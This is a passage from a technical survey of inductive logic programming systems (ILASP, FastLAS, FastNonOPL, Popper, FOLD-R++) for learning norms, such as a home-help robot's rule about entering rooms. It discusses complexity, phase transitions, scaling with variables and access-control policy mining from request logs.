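A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A DP problem combines an NP question with one whose "no" answers have short proofs. ILASP needs the first kind of question for positive examples and the second for negative ones. Σ₂ᴾ is one level above NP, so confirming a hypothesis could be hard even if somebody had guessed the right one.

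ILASP's extra generality therefore costs nothing in these terms compared with cautious induction. Brave induction is easier, but it cannot in practice learn constraints.

The results concern the hardest tasks of each size. If some widely held conjectures in computer science are true, no algorithm can solve all of these tasks in time that grows only moderately with their size. The results don't show how common such tasks are, or at what size they become unmanageable. Scheduling and product configuration are also hard in the worst case, but people use ASP for both.

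Many norms also fall below the highest level of difficulty. The robot's program has a single answer set in each situation, which a computer can find quickly once grounding has replaced the variables with constants. Checking a hypothesis is then easy, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. That can still be hard, but solvers handle such problems much better than the worst case suggests.

Alphonse and Osmani (2009), in *Empirical Study of Relational Learning Algorithms in the Phase Transition Framework*, looked at typical difficulty instead. They generated random learning tasks and measured how often some rule fitted all the examples. Such a rule almost always existed when there were few examples and almost never when there were many. For rules with five variables, the chance was about even at four positive and four negative examples. In other problems of this general kind, the hardest instances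 lie near such a crossover, and away from it a solution is usually easy to find or rule out.

The number of candidate rules also limited the experiments. In this setup, a rule may include one condition for each pair of variables. Five variables give 10 pairs and 2^10 = 1,024 rules, and six give 15 pairs and 32,768 rules. Seven give 21 pairs and about 2.1 million rules, which was more than Alphonse and Osmani's complete solver could handle. The crossover at four or five examples can't be carried over to norm learning, because their examples were random, whereas people's judgments usually follow some norm, however imperfectly.

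### The critical region

Besides searching the rule space, a learner has to test whether a rule covers an example. This is easy for the robot's norm, which has only one variable. But in a situation with 39 objects, a rule with four variables has 39^4, or about 2.3 million, possible assignments of objects to variables. The learner may have to repeat such a test for every candidate rule.

In *Relational Learning as Search in a Critical Region*, Botta, Giordana and colleagues (2003) created 451 artificial problems to study how this test affects learning. Each problem hid one target rule with four variables and between 5 and about 30 conditions, each using a different two-place predicate. Each example contained between 12 and about 40 objects, and 100 randomly chosen pairs of those objects satisfied each predicate. The learner received 100 positive and 100 negative examples.

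Whether a rule matches such an example by chance depends mainly on the number m of conditions and the number L of objects. There are L^4 assignments, and each condition holds for a given pair of objects with probability 100/L^2, so the expected number of matching assignments is

L^4 × (100/L^2)^m

With 5 conditions and 15 objects, the expected number is about 880, so practically every rule of that length matches every random example. With 10 conditions and 35 objects, it is about 0.00002, and practically no rule matches. A rule matches some random examples and not others only in a narrow band between these extremes, for instance with 10 conditions and 20 objects, where the expected number is 0.15. This sharp change is called a phase transition, by analogy with water turning to steam.

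The change matters because many learners build a rule step by step, starting with an empty body and repeatedly adding the condition that best separates the positive examples from the negative ones. As long as every short rule matches every example, no condition separates them better than another, so the choice of condition is arbitrary.

Botta and colleagues tested three learners of this period. Wherever the target rule lay, all three returned rules in or near the narrow band. None of them found an accurate rule in one region of problems. The chance of failure didn't rise steadily with the length of the target, and some longer rules were easier to approximate than shorter ones. The number of possible rules is therefore a poor guide to which tasks these learners will fail at.

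Saitta, Giordana and Cornuéjols (2011), in *Phase transitions and relational learning*, report experiments with four learners, including PROGOL. They add that better search methods can partly reduce the computation needed for matching, but that going from four variables to five makes it a severe limit again, because a learner has to perform hundreds of thousands of matching tests.

The strongest challenge came from Alphonse and Osmani (2007), in *On the connection between the phase transition of the covering test*. They pointed out that all the tested learners generate candidate rules without regard to the examples and use the examples only to score them. They first repeated part of the experiment with FOIL, one of the original learners, limiting it to rules of the same form as the target. FOIL did even worse than before, failing on every problem they tried. On eight representative problems,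 its accuracy on new examples was between 46 and 58 per cent, about as good as guessing. It returned between 36 and 91 rules for each problem, although a single rule would have been correct.

Then they replaced some of the negative examples with near-misses, which lack just one of the features that made a positive example positive. There was one near-miss for each condition in the target rule. FOIL still failed everywhere, because the near-misses didn't change the scores of short rules. PROPAL, a learner that uses negative examples to decide which conditions to add, found the exact target every time. It took less than 20 minutes on a desktop computer for targets of up to 14 conditions, and several hours for the hardest ones.

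This refutes the claim that the phase transition defeats every learner. It doesn't show that PROPAL would do well on ordinary data, because Alphonse and Osmani constructed the near-misses using the target rule, which a real learner doesn't know.

In norm learning, however, people may be able to provide near-misses. The home-help robot's cases 2 to 5 are near-misses because each removes one of the four features that made case 1 a violation. This is a large part of why five cases were enough. A resident can provide more by answering questions such as "Would it still have been wrong if Anna had called the robot in?" A log of what a robot happened to do might contain few near-misses.

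The artificial problems are also larger than the published norms. Even their shortest target had five two-place conditions, which is longer than the robot's whole norm. Their facts were random, unlike the facts in a real home. The experiments therefore give reason for concern about long norms with many relations, but little evidence about norms with three or four simple conditions.

### More predicates for the home-help robot

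Suppose the residents' grandchildren and guests come to stay, one of the residents falls ill, and people want a say in whether the robot enters a room. The simplest extension adds four predicates about rooms: `child_in(R)`, `guest_in(R)`, `ill_in(R)` and `consent_in(R)`. The first row of the table below has the original four conditions, and the next four rows add these predicates one at a time.

| Vocabulary | Possible atoms | Rules if the designer fixes each atom's form | Rules if every atom may be negated |
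|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 4 | 16 | 81 |
| Children added | 5 | 32 | 243 |
| Guests added | 6 | 64 | 729 |
| Illness added | 7 | 128 | 2,187 |
| Consent added | 8 | 256 | 6,561 |
| Predicates about one person instead | 9 | 512 | 19,683 |
| Two people and guardianship | 18 | 262,144 | 387,420,489 |

The growth is harmless up to this point, because a computer can easily list 6,561 rules. But the room predicates are too coarse to record who consented. If Anna and a guest are both in the bedroom and one of them agrees to the robot coming in, `consent_in(bedroom)` is true whichever of them agreed, so no rule can distinguish the two cases.

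To fix this, the designer can describe people instead, with the predicates `in(P,R)`, `child(P)`, `guest(P)`, `ill(P)` and `consents(P)`. Together with the original four conditions, these make nine atoms for one person and one room, which is still manageable.

A small child can't give consent, however, so the norm has to refer to a parent or another guardian:

```
violation :- enters(R), in(P,R), child(P), guardian(Q,P),
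             not consents(Q), not emergency.
```

This rule has two variables for people. The five predicates about people therefore yield ten atoms, and `guardian` yields four, since either variable can stand in either place. With the original four conditions, that makes 18 atoms and about 387 million possible rules. Treating rules that differ only by swapping the two variables as the same rule removes at most half of them. Adding the second person and one further predicate multiplies the number of possible rules by almost 20,000, compared with a factor of 81 when four new predicates were added to the original 81 rules.

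Limiting rules to six conditions, the number this rule needs, reduces the 387 million candidates to about 1.5 million. If the designer also decides in advance whether each atom can appear plain or with `not`, 31,180 rules remain. A list that long may well be practical, but the designer has then made many of the decisions the learner was supposed to make.

Even this vocabulary may be too small. The rule derives a violation if any guardian has not consented, so a child with two parents needs consent from both. If the residents think one parent's consent is enough, the rule needs another predicate that is true when at least one guardian has consented.

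The number of judgments residents must make can grow much more slowly than the rule space. A yes-or-no judgment splits the remaining rules into two groups, so a well-chosen case can remove half of them. Cases 2 to 5 each did this, taking the robot from 16 rules to 8, 4, 2 and 1. At that rate, 13 judgments would single out one rule from 6,561, and 29 would be enough for 387 million. Singling out a set of thirty rules from the largest space in the table would take at least about 750 judgments. Real cases would rarely split the rules so evenly, and conflicting judgments would raise the number further. Still, a few residents could judge several hundred cases over some months, whereas ILASP would have to list all 387 million rules before it could start learning.

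## Learners that avoid listing every candidate rule

Most of the 387 million rules ILASP would have to list for the guardianship norm are irrelevant to the cases the residents have judged. FastLAS starts from the cases and writes down only rules that could help explain them. Popper tests one small hypothesis at a time and uses each failure to rule out many others. The FOLD family builds a rule by adding whichever condition looks best at each step.

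### FastLAS in four steps

Law and colleagues explain FastLAS with the example that has 72 candidate rules. Their atoms are single letters, but the same example can describe a robot at a bedroom door that either knocks or walks in. The permitted conditions are `occupied` and `emergency`, each with or without `not`, plus `music` and `lamp` (music is playing, a lamp is on), which only appear without it. A resident has judged three situations:

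| Situation | Facts | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | `walk_in` | `knock` |
| B | `occupied`, `music` | `knock` | `walk_in` |
| C | `occupied`, `lamp` | `knock` | `walk_in` |

FastLAS first constructs the longest rules that could be useful. For each right conclusion, it writes a rule with every permitted condition that is true in that situation:

```
walk_in :- not occupied, not emergency.
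knock   :- occupied, not emergency, music.
knock   :- occupied, not emergency, lamp.
```

It does the same for the wrong conclusions, which gives three forbidden rules:

```
knock   :- not occupied, not emergency.
walk_in :- occupied, not emergency, music.
walk_in :- occupied, not emergency, lamp.
```

Deleting conditions from a forbidden rule doesn't make it acceptable, because the shorter rule still derives the wrong conclusion. For example, `knock :- not emergency.` would make the robot knock at an empty room.

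FastLAS then generalises. Both `knock` rules contain `occupied` and `not emergency`, so it adds `knock :- occupied, not emergency.`, which covers both situations B and C.

FastLAS then optimises each of these four rules by deleting as many conditions as it can without producing a shortened version of a forbidden rule. The first rule becomes `walk_in :- not occupied.` and the general `knock` rule becomes `knock :- occupied.` The two longer `knock` rules can shrink to the same rule, so only two of the 72 candidates remain.

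Finally, the solver Clingo picks the remaining rules that together cover all the examples with the smallest total length. Here it needs both rules, with a total length of 4. Neither rule mentions emergencies, because none of the judged situations involved one.

The saving is larger for the home-help robot, where the eight predicates about rooms allowed 6,561 possible rules. From the five original cases, FastLAS would write two long rules for the one violation, one describing the bedroom that the robot entered and the other describing the two empty rooms. Case 2 also has empty rooms but no violation, which rules out the second rule and anything the two have in common. The first rule shrinks to the four-condition norm, the only candidate left for the solver.

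### Why an optimal hypothesis survives

Law and colleagues argue for this by showing that every rule in any optimal hypothesis can be replaced with one that FastLAS keeps. They first lengthen the rule by adding every condition that holds wherever it derives something right. The longer rule still derives the same right conclusions, and the first two steps always produce it. The optimisation step then looks for the best-scoring acceptable version of the longer rule. The original rule is one acceptable version, so the version that FastLAS keeps must score at least as well. Replacing every rule this way gives a hypothesis that is just as good and uses only rules that FastLAS kept.

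The generalisation step is essential here because `knock :- music.` is as short as `knock :- occupied.` and derives nothing wrong in the three situations. Without that step, FastLAS could have kept one rule about music and another about lamps, and would then have needed three rules with a total length of 6.

The argument also assumes that a hypothesis's score is the sum of its rules' scores, plus any penalties for uncovered examples. It also requires that learned rules not use each other's conclusions, because otherwise replacing one rule could change what another derives.

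Older learners such as Progol and Aleph also start from a very long rule for an example. But they handle one positive example at a time and add the best rule for it to the hypothesis. The final set of rules may not be the best possible set, even if each rule was the best available choice.

Penalties complicate the optimisation step because a rule that gets one penalised example wrong may still be worth having, so FastLAS keeps several versions of a rule. It starts with the version that adds least to the score being minimised, and each further version has to avoid at least one mistake made by every version before it.

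### Tests on sentences and video

Law and colleagues tested FastLAS on two tasks that other researchers had used for similar systems. In the first, sentence chunking, the learner has to find rules that split a sentence into short phrases, given the part of speech of each word. The second uses CAVIAR, a set of surveillance videos in which people's activities are labelled by hand, and the learner has to find out when two people start and stop meeting.

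| Learner | Chunking, 100 examples | Chunking, 500 examples | CAVIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastLAS | F1 0.751, 0.9 s | F1 0.768, 4.5 s | F1 0.907, 264 s |
| ILASP3 | F1 0.757, 210 s | F1 0.777, 1,051 s | F1 0.837, 523 s |
| INSPIRE | F1 0.733 | F1 0.712 | not tested |
| OLED | not tested | not tested | F1 0.792, 107 s |

On chunking, FastLAS was over 200 times as fast as ILASP3, and the small difference in F1 was not statistically significant. Both took about five times as long for five times as many examples, so FastLAS did not change how running time grows with the number of examples. INSPIRE uses the same scoring function but doesn't guarantee an optimal answer, and apparently still hit its 30-minute time limit in some runs.

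The CAVIAR result is more relevant to norms because the rules relate two people. ILASP3 had to list every candidate rule, so Law and colleagues cut its rule space to 3,370 rules by limiting rule length, allowing each predicate only once per rule, and adding common-sense constraints, such as that nobody walks and runs at the same time. FastLAS had a space of over 2^44 (about 18 trillion) rules. It still took half as long as ILASP3, and the rules it learned were outside ILASP3's smaller space.

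Both systems return an optimal hypothesis from the space they are given, so the higher F1 score most likely comes from the larger space. This is the best evidence that listing every rule can worsen what a system learns as well as slow it down. OLED was faster than both but less accurate, and it doesn't guarantee an optimal hypothesis. Its running time comes from an earlier paper.

A learning task can have more than one optimal answer. When D'Asaro ran FastLAS on part of the CAVIAR data, it returned thirteen rules. Under one of them, a meeting starts when two people are both active and within a distance of 25 of each other. The number of rules was stable, but the distance thresholds and the choice between rules that scored equally well changed from run to run. This would be a drawback for a norm, since the residents might approve one rule and get a slightly different one the next time FastLAS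 ran.

### What FastLAS gave up

FastLAS is faster partly because it learns fewer kinds of programs than ILASP. It can't learn recursive rules, in which a predicate depends on itself. It also can't use one learned predicate as a condition for another, so it can't learn, in one task, both `violation` and a duty to report every violation. The designer could have FastLAS learn `violation` first, then add the result to the background knowledge for a second task. D'Asaro recommends a similar solution for recursion, which is allowed in the background knowledge. For example, the designer can recursively define which rooms the robot can reach, and learned rules can use that definition as an ordinary condition.

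FastLAS also can't learn choice rules, such as one that lets the robot either wait or come back later. It can't learn preferences either, such as that waking a resident is better than waking a guest. ILASP can learn both. *FastLOAS*, a separate system related to FastLAS, learns preferences from pairs of examples in which someone has marked one as better, but every example must have a single answer set.

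The first version of FastLAS also required the background knowledge and context to have exactly one answer set for each example, and it required the examples to mention the predicate it was learning. The second requirement is awkward for norms because people often complain about what went wrong without saying what would have been allowed.

### Learning permissions from faults

FastNonOPL removed both restrictions. Law, Russo and colleagues, in *Scalable Non-observational Predicate Learning in ASP* (2021), describe the method, which is now part of FastLAS. D'Asaro illustrates it with this background rule:

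```
fault :- did(A), not permitted(A), act(A).
```

A fault occurs if somebody does something that is not permitted. The examples record only faults, but the learner has to find rules for `permitted`. The original algorithm finds no solution because that predicate appears in none of the examples, but FastNonOPL recovers the rule.

It does so by working out what could explain each example. If the robot vacuums and a resident reports no fault, vacuuming must be permitted, so there is only one explanation. If the robot vacuums and opens a drawer, and the resident reports a fault without saying which act caused it, then either vacuuming or opening the drawer is not permitted, so there are two explanations. Law and colleagues call these explanations possibilities.

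To find them, FastNonOPL starts with an explanation that requires nothing and looks for conclusions that would contradict the example. In the second case, the fault would disappear if both acts were permitted, so FastNonOPL forbids one conclusion or the other, which gives the two possibilities. In other tasks, it can also add a conclusion that restores the observed result. It then builds the reduced rule set as before. The final hypothesis has to cover at least one possibility for each example instead of all of them, and it is still optimal.

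Law and colleagues tested this on an agent that moves around a grid of 100 cells with walls, locked cells and links between distant cells. It had to learn which moves are valid from 50 valid and 50 invalid episodes. An invalid label meant only that at least one move had been wrong, much as a resident might come home and be able to tell only that the robot did something wrong during the day. FastNonOPL and ILASP both reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on 1,000 test episodes, but FastNonOPL was faster and considered less than 1 per cent as many rules. However, the labels contained no mistakes, and the correct definition needed only two rules.

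They also made the CAVIAR task harder by recording only whether anyone in the scene was meeting, not who. FastNonOPL's F1 score fell from 0.917 to 0.883, and ILASP's from 0.846 to 0.827. The rule space had the same declarations as in the earlier test, although this paper reports its size as over 2^42 rules, or about 4 trillion.

Finding the possibilities takes time. On the easier CAVIAR task, someone can work out in advance which conclusions each example requires, and the original FastLAS then took 76 seconds. FastNonOPL, which works out the conclusions itself, took 298 seconds and had almost the same F1 score. If the robot did fifty things in a day and one of them was wrong, there would be fifty possibilities, so complaints are much more useful soon after the act.

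### Adding cases over time

Residents judge new cases as they happen, and restarting the learner after each one would waste most of its earlier work. *Search Space Expansion for Efficient Incremental Inductive Logic Programming from Streamed Data* (Law et al., 2022) describes IncrementalLAS, which keeps the reduced rule set and expands it when new examples arrive. The result is still optimal for all the examples so far, and updating is significantly faster than rerunning FastLAS from scratch.

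D'Asaro demonstrates this with a small case. FastLAS learns `p :- a.` from two examples and saves its intermediate results in a file. When a third example contradicts that rule, FastLAS reads the file and changes the rule to `p :- b.` Learning from all three examples at once gives the same rule.

This prevents early mistakes from persisting, as they can in learners that only patch their existing rules. The downside for the residents is that one new judgment can make the learner swap a rule they had already checked for a quite different one.

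### The cost of extra variables

FastLAS can have a lot of work to do even when its final set of candidates is small. D'Asaro measured this with a task about eight points connected by various relations. The correct rule is that one point relates to another if there is an edge in the opposite direction, which takes two variables. D'Asaro then raised the maximum number of variables per rule and changed nothing else.

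| Variable limit | Candidates kept | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 s |
| 3 | 2 | 0.09 s |
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 s |
| 5 | no result | stopped after 2 minutes |

FastLAS learned the same rule in each of the three completed runs. It spent the extra time constructing the long rules in the first step. A long rule contains every permitted condition that is true for a particular choice of objects, and the numbers of possible conditions and choices both grow with the number of variables. The four two-place conditions in this task give 16 possible atoms with two variables, 64 with four and 100 with five. With eight points to choose from, there are 64 ways to assign a point to each of two variables and 32,768 ways to assign a point to each of five.

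Extra predicates also increase the time. At a limit of four variables, going from one permitted predicate to three raised it from 0.09 to 0.44 seconds. Adding a fourth, which requires two points to be different, raised it to 1.74 seconds. Such comparisons increase the time especially sharply because they apply to every pair of variables.

D'Asaro advises setting the limit as low as the intended rule allows. That is easy if the designer already knows the rule, but much harder if nobody has written the norm down. The guardianship norm has three variables: a room, a child and a guardian. A designer could start with a limit of two and raise it whenever FastLAS finds no solution. But this only works if the examples are binding. If they have penalties, FastLAS can always leave some uncovered, so a limit that is too low may produce a poor norm without warning.

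These times come from a single artificial task on a laptop, and other tasks may reach their limit earlier or later. Still, the times show that relations between many things slow FastLAS down, even though it avoids listing the rule space.

### Popper and learning from failures

Popper generates and tests hypotheses in a loop instead of building a reduced rule set in advance. *Symmetry Breaking for Inductive Logic Programming* (Cropper, Cerna and Järvisalo, 2025) describes four stages in the current version's loop. An answer set program generates a hypothesis, starting with the shortest. Popper then tests the hypothesis on the examples. If the hypothesis derives at least one positive example and no negative ones, Popper saves it and looks for the smallest combination of saved hypotheses that derives all the positive examples. Popper then uses the test result to constrain the hypotheses it generates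 next.

Suppose a rule's body can use any combination of eight conditions, which gives 256 possible bodies. Popper tries the rule that entering a room is a violation if somebody invited the robot. This rule derives none of the violations that the residents reported, so Popper discards all 128 bodies that include that condition.

*Learning Logic Programs by Combining Programs* (Cropper and Hocquette, 2023) introduced the combining stage, which lets Popper learn the parts of a large program separately. For a normative domain with dozens of rules, generating all the rules together would take far longer.

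Two recent additions reduce the search further. One removes duplicate rules, which differ only in the names of their variables. Finding every duplicate is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same structure, for which no fast general method is known. Cropper and colleagues therefore use a simpler test that removes many duplicates but always keeps at least one copy of each rule. On a puzzle about trains, Popper without this test took 125 seconds to generate hypotheses with up to seven variables and 1,411 seconds with up to eight, and it reached the one-hour limit with up to nine. With the test, the same three runs took 4, 7 and 17 seconds.

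That was a favourable case. Across 449 tasks, total learning time fell significantly on 128 and rose on 12, with no clear difference on the rest. Popper handled nine variables in 17 seconds and FastLAS had trouble with five, but the tasks were different, so these results don't show that Popper is faster.

The other addition is Shrinker, a program that inspects the background knowledge before learning starts. *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* (Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna, 2025) shows that many rules are pointless whatever the examples are. For instance, no number is both odd and even, so no useful rule requires a number to be both. With ten seconds for this inspection, learning time fell on 178 of 419 tasks, by an average of 20 minutes, and rose on 18. On one task, it fell from ten hours to 33 seconds.

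Shrinker treats whatever is missing from the background knowledge as false. If none of the children on record has ever been a guest, it would infer that no child can be a guest and remove every rule about child guests. The norm for visiting grandchildren might then be impossible to learn. A designer who anticipates such combinations can avoid this by including them in the background knowledge.

Exceptions are Popper's main weakness for norms. In its basic form, it learns rules without `not`, so the designer would have to supply a predicate such as `uninvited(R)`. *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention* (2023) extends the method to rules with `not` and to predicates that the learner invents. In one example, to express that all the cones in a scene are red, the learner invents a predicate meaning that some cone is not red and negates it. The method could in principle also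 invent the predicate that the guardianship norm lacked, which is true when at least one guardian has consented. However, Shrinker's guarantees don't cover programs with `not`. A rule whose body can never be true is useless by itself, but another rule may use the negation of its head.

Popper can handle mistakes in the data by balancing the length of a hypothesis against the number of examples it gets wrong. *HyDI* (2026) uses this trade-off to learn rules for a large classification of chemicals. If every mistake carries the same penalty, though, getting an example with a fire wrong counts no more than getting any other example wrong. FastLAS lets the designer set a higher penalty for the fire.

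*Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) uses Popper to learn an ordered sequence of rules from demonstrations of a robot task. The rules then constrain the robot's planning. The learner receives encoded object positions rather than camera images.

*ALBI* (2026) replaces Popper's generator with a language model. The model proposes a hypothesis, a logic program tests it, and the model tries again using the feedback. ALBI solved every task, in 1.4 to 1.7 attempts on average. It also needed less guidance than Popper, because nobody had to limit the number of variables or the length of rules. But Popper was 3 to 20 times as fast and is guaranteed to find a solution if one exists. All the tasks came from Popper's own benchmarks, and the model may have seen related material in training. The result is promising for norms whose form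 nobody knows in advance, but it doesn't show that the method works on unfamiliar vocabularies.

### Defaults first, exceptions second

The FOLD family makes exceptions central to the search. *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2017) introduced the original algorithm, and *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (2019) explains it with four animals. Tweety and Et can fly, while Polly and Kitty can't. FOLD first learns the default that birds fly, which excludes Kitty but wrongly includes Polly, a penguin. It then swaps the positive and negative examples and looks for a rule that covers Polly but not the animals that fly. The result is:

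```
fly(X) :- bird(X), not ab0(X).
ab0(X) :- penguin(X).
```

The invented predicate `ab0` marks an abnormal case. FOLD can repeat the swap to learn exceptions to exceptions. If the home-help robot's cases had a feature for entering an occupied room, FOLD would produce the residents' norm in a form that is arguably easier to read than the original:

```
violation(X) :- enters_occupied(X), not ab0(X).
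ab0(X) :- invited(X).
ab0(X) :- emergency(X).
```

*FOLD-R++* (2021) is a faster version for tables that mix numbers and categories. As *FOLD-TR* (2022) also describes, FOLD-R++ repeatedly adds the condition with the highest information gain, which measures how well a condition separates positive examples from negative ones. It stops when no condition helps or when few enough negative examples remain, based on a ratio the user sets, and then learns the exceptions. In one experiment with a ratio of 0.5, it produced 13 rules in about ten seconds.

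This method is greedy because it takes the best next condition without considering what could follow. Suppose a lamp should be on in an occupied room and off in an empty one, and the four combinations of occupancy and lamp state are equally common in the cases. Half of the cases with an occupied room are violations, and so are half of those with the lamp on. Neither condition alone has any information gain, so a greedy learner has no basis for starting with either. Two rules with two conditions each would explain every case, and a learner that guarantees an optimal answer would find them if its language bias allowed them.

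When the original FOLD finds no pattern, it lists the remaining positive examples, which also helps reveal mistakes in the data. But a list of past violations doesn't help determine whether a new case is a violation.

FOLD-R++ has newer versions, FOLD-SE and FOLD-RM, but they may be harder to obtain. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) used FOLD-R++ partly because access to the newer versions was limited.

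### How the learners compare

| Learner | Optimal answer | Exceptions | Relations | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILASP | Yes | Yes, and also choices and preferences | Yes, including recursion | A penalty for each example |
| FastLAS | Yes, if the costs of rules add up | Yes, for conditions that the designer allows to be negated | Yes, without recursion; slow with many variables | A penalty for each example |
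| FastNonOPL | Yes | As in FastLAS | As in FastLAS, and the target can be unobserved | A penalty for each example |
| Popper | Yes, if the search finishes in time | Only in an extended version | Yes, including recursion | Rule length balanced against mistakes |
| FOLD-R++ | No | Yes, including exceptions to exceptions | Only as columns that somebody has prepared | A threshold set by the user |

For norms, the column on relations probably matters most. A table of cases works well when each case concerns one act with a fixed list of features. The guardianship norm doesn't fit that form, because a room may contain several children and a child may have several guardians. Somebody could add a column that is true when a child in the room has a guardian who hasn't consented, but that column would already contain most of the norm.

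FastLAS suits norms of this kind better than the other learners here. It handles relations and exceptions together, and a designer can give rare but serious cases a high penalty. Its main practical limit is the number of people and things that a single rule has to relate.

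## Learning access-control policies from request logs

Access control is the strongest evidence that rule learners can handle more than toy norms. An access-control policy specifies who in an organisation may read, change or approve what, so its rules are permissions. Organisations also log people's requests and whether the system granted them, which gives a learner far more cases than a few residents or ethicists could judge.

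Most of this research concerns attribute-based access control, where rules refer to attributes, such as a person's role or a document's type, instead of listing individual people and documents. Policy mining is the task of recovering such rules from logs. Xu and Stoller (2014), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, presented what was to their knowledge the first algorithm for this task, and noted that the task is close to inductive logic programming (ILP).

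In one example, the log has only three entries. A lecturer added a score to a course's gradebook and read a score in it, and a teaching assistant added a score. The algorithm returns the rule that anyone who teaches a course may add and read scores in its gradebook. This rule also lets the assistant read scores, although the log has no such entry. A mining algorithm has to allow some permissions that the log doesn't show, because a log contains only what people happened to request.

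### A real log and a generated one

Law and colleagues tested FastLAS on two datasets, one of which is a log that Amazon released for a prediction contest. According to a thesis by Cotrini, the log has more than 12,000 users and 7,000 permissions, and fewer than 7 per cent of the users had requested any given permission. It describes users by several attributes but resources only by an ID number, so FastLAS learned separate rules for each resource.

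The other dataset, Project Management, comes from a policy of about ten rules that Xu and Stoller wrote by hand. The rules cover what managers, project leaders, accountants, contractors and others may do with budgets, schedules and tasks. Under one rule, people working on a project may read its non-proprietary tasks and ask to take them on, provided they have the required expertise. A program generated the requests and the policy determined the answers, so the labels contain no human disagreement, and researchers can compare the learned rules with those in the policy.

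Xu and Stoller's algorithm recovered this policy exactly from logs that covered every permission. The older ILP system Progol did badly on the same task. Of the permissions granted by either its policy or the true one, only 37 per cent were granted by both.

### Wrongful refusals and wrongful access

Law and colleagues compared three ways of scoring rules. The length score ranks shorter rules higher, as in the earlier examples. The coverage score ranks a rule higher the more correct decisions it explains. The third score improves with every additional useful rule, so FastLAS returns as many as it can, which widens access if the rules specify when to grant it.

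They split each log into ten parts and, for each part, learned rules from the other nine and tested them on that part. They also reversed the task, so that FastLAS learned which requests to refuse and the system granted the rest. The table shows the results for Project Management. Recall is the share of permitted requests that the learned policy grants, and precision is the share of its grants that the true policy permits.

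| Learned rules | Score | Recall | Precision | F1 | Permitted requests refused, per 1,000 | Forbidden requests granted, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to grant | Length | 0.905 | 0.951 | 0.928 | 95 | 47 |
| When to grant | Coverage | 0.892 | 0.949 | 0.919 | 108 | 48 |
| When to grant | Most rules | 0.991 | 0.917 | 0.952 | 9 | 90 |
| When to refuse | Length | 0.974 | 0.935 | 0.954 | 26 | 68 |
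| When to refuse | Coverage | 0.969 | 0.941 | 0.955 | 31 | 61 |
| When to refuse | Most rules | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 34 | 35 |
| None (grant everything) | | 1 | 0.911 | 0.953 | 0 | 98 |

The last two columns and the bottom row are estimates. They assume the ratio D'Asaro reports for one of the ten training sets, 409 permitted requests to 40 forbidden ones, or about 98 forbidden requests for every 1,000 permitted.

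When FastLAS learns when to grant access, switching from the length score to the most-rules score cuts wrongful refusals from 95 to 9 but nearly doubles wrongful access. Law and colleagues suggest that the permissive policy might suit healthcare, where a refusal can be dangerous, and that the strict one might suit security domains.

This choice is hard to see from F1 scores, because a policy that grants every request scores about 0.95 without learning anything. The length and coverage policies for granting score lower, and the most-rules policy scores about the same because it grants almost everything. Learning when to refuse gives the best result, but it is risky because the system then grants any kind of request that the log never covered.

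On the Amazon log, the most-rules score raised recall from 0.782 to 0.820 and lowered precision only from 0.957 to 0.955. F1 was between 0.861 and 0.882 for rules about granting, and about 0.96 for rules about refusing. Cotrini reports that more than 95 per cent of requests in such logs were granted. If the tested resources are typical, granting every request would give an F1 of about 0.97, higher than any of the learned policies.

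### Requests that nobody made

Cotrini explains why ordinary tests penalize permissive rules so little. People mostly request what they need for their work, so refusals are rare and usually result from honest mistakes. The log contains hardly any requests from people with bad intentions, so testing a policy on part of that log can't show what it would let such people do.

In Cotrini's example, an organisation has 48 employees in France and the United States. Every French engineer, manager and secretary has requested and received a certain permission, but no French technician has ever asked for it. The rule "everyone in France may have access" makes no mistakes on the log, so an ordinary test reveals no problem. But the rule also gives access to all the French technicians, though the log contains no evidence that they should have it.

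Cotrini therefore proposed a test that also counts requests outside the log. In the version that Law and colleagues use, everyone who appears in the log but never asked for a particular resource counts as someone the policy should refuse. Precision becomes

tp / (tp + fp + u)

where tp is the number of people the policy rightly admits, fp is the number it admits although the log shows a refusal, and u is the number it admits who never asked. Combining this precision with ordinary recall gives the universal F1.

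Every method scores very low on this measure. Law and colleagues tested four Amazon resources, and FastLAS reached only 0.01 to 0.04 with the three scores described above. They then designed a score for this purpose, under which a rule costs

1 + A / √G

where A is the number of people the rule admits and G is how many of them had received access in the log. A rule that admits 100 people, 25 of whom had received access, costs 21. If it admits only 30 people, including the same 25, it costs 7. With this score FastLAS reached 0.05 to 0.11. Cotrini's own miner, Rhapsody, reached 0.04 to 0.10, and a standard decision-tree learner 0.04 to 0.12. FastLAS was best on three of the four resources, but by small margins.

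Law and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores. Far more people never asked for a resource than asked for it, and some of those who never asked would probably have received access. Suppose 100 people have access to a resource, and a policy admits all of them plus 1,900 colleagues who never asked. The policy's universal F1 is below 0.1, even if half of those colleagues have jobs that entitle them to access. The measure may help rank policies, but a score of 0.12 doesn't mean a policy is wrong 88 per cent of the time. Law and colleagues agree with the motivation for universal F1 but make no claims for it as a statistical measure.

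Treating an access that nobody requested as forbidden makes sense in security. Cotrini points out that people report a wrongful refusal and an administrator can fix it, whereas wrongful access may go unnoticed until someone abuses it. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* makes a similar assumption for Amazon's cloud service and tightens policies towards the permissions people use. The assumption would be strange in a home. If the robot has never opened the bathroom window, that hardly shows the residents would object.

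Xu and Stoller's miner recovered policies exactly in their own tests, but it did poorly on sparse logs in Cotrini's experiments. The real logs in those experiments held less than 10 per cent of all possible requests, and the miner had an F1 score of 0 in most cases.

### From 55 rules to nine

D'Asaro repeated the Project Management experiment with a newer version of FastLAS. Each request has up to thirteen attributes, such as the person's role, the type of resource and the action. The vocabulary lets a rule compare each attribute only with a fixed value. Learning took about twenty seconds and produced some 55 rules with an F1 of 0.929, almost exactly the published 0.928. Two of them are:

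```
accept :- action_action_type(setschedule), subject_role(planner).
accept :- subject_user_id(pj13__0).
```

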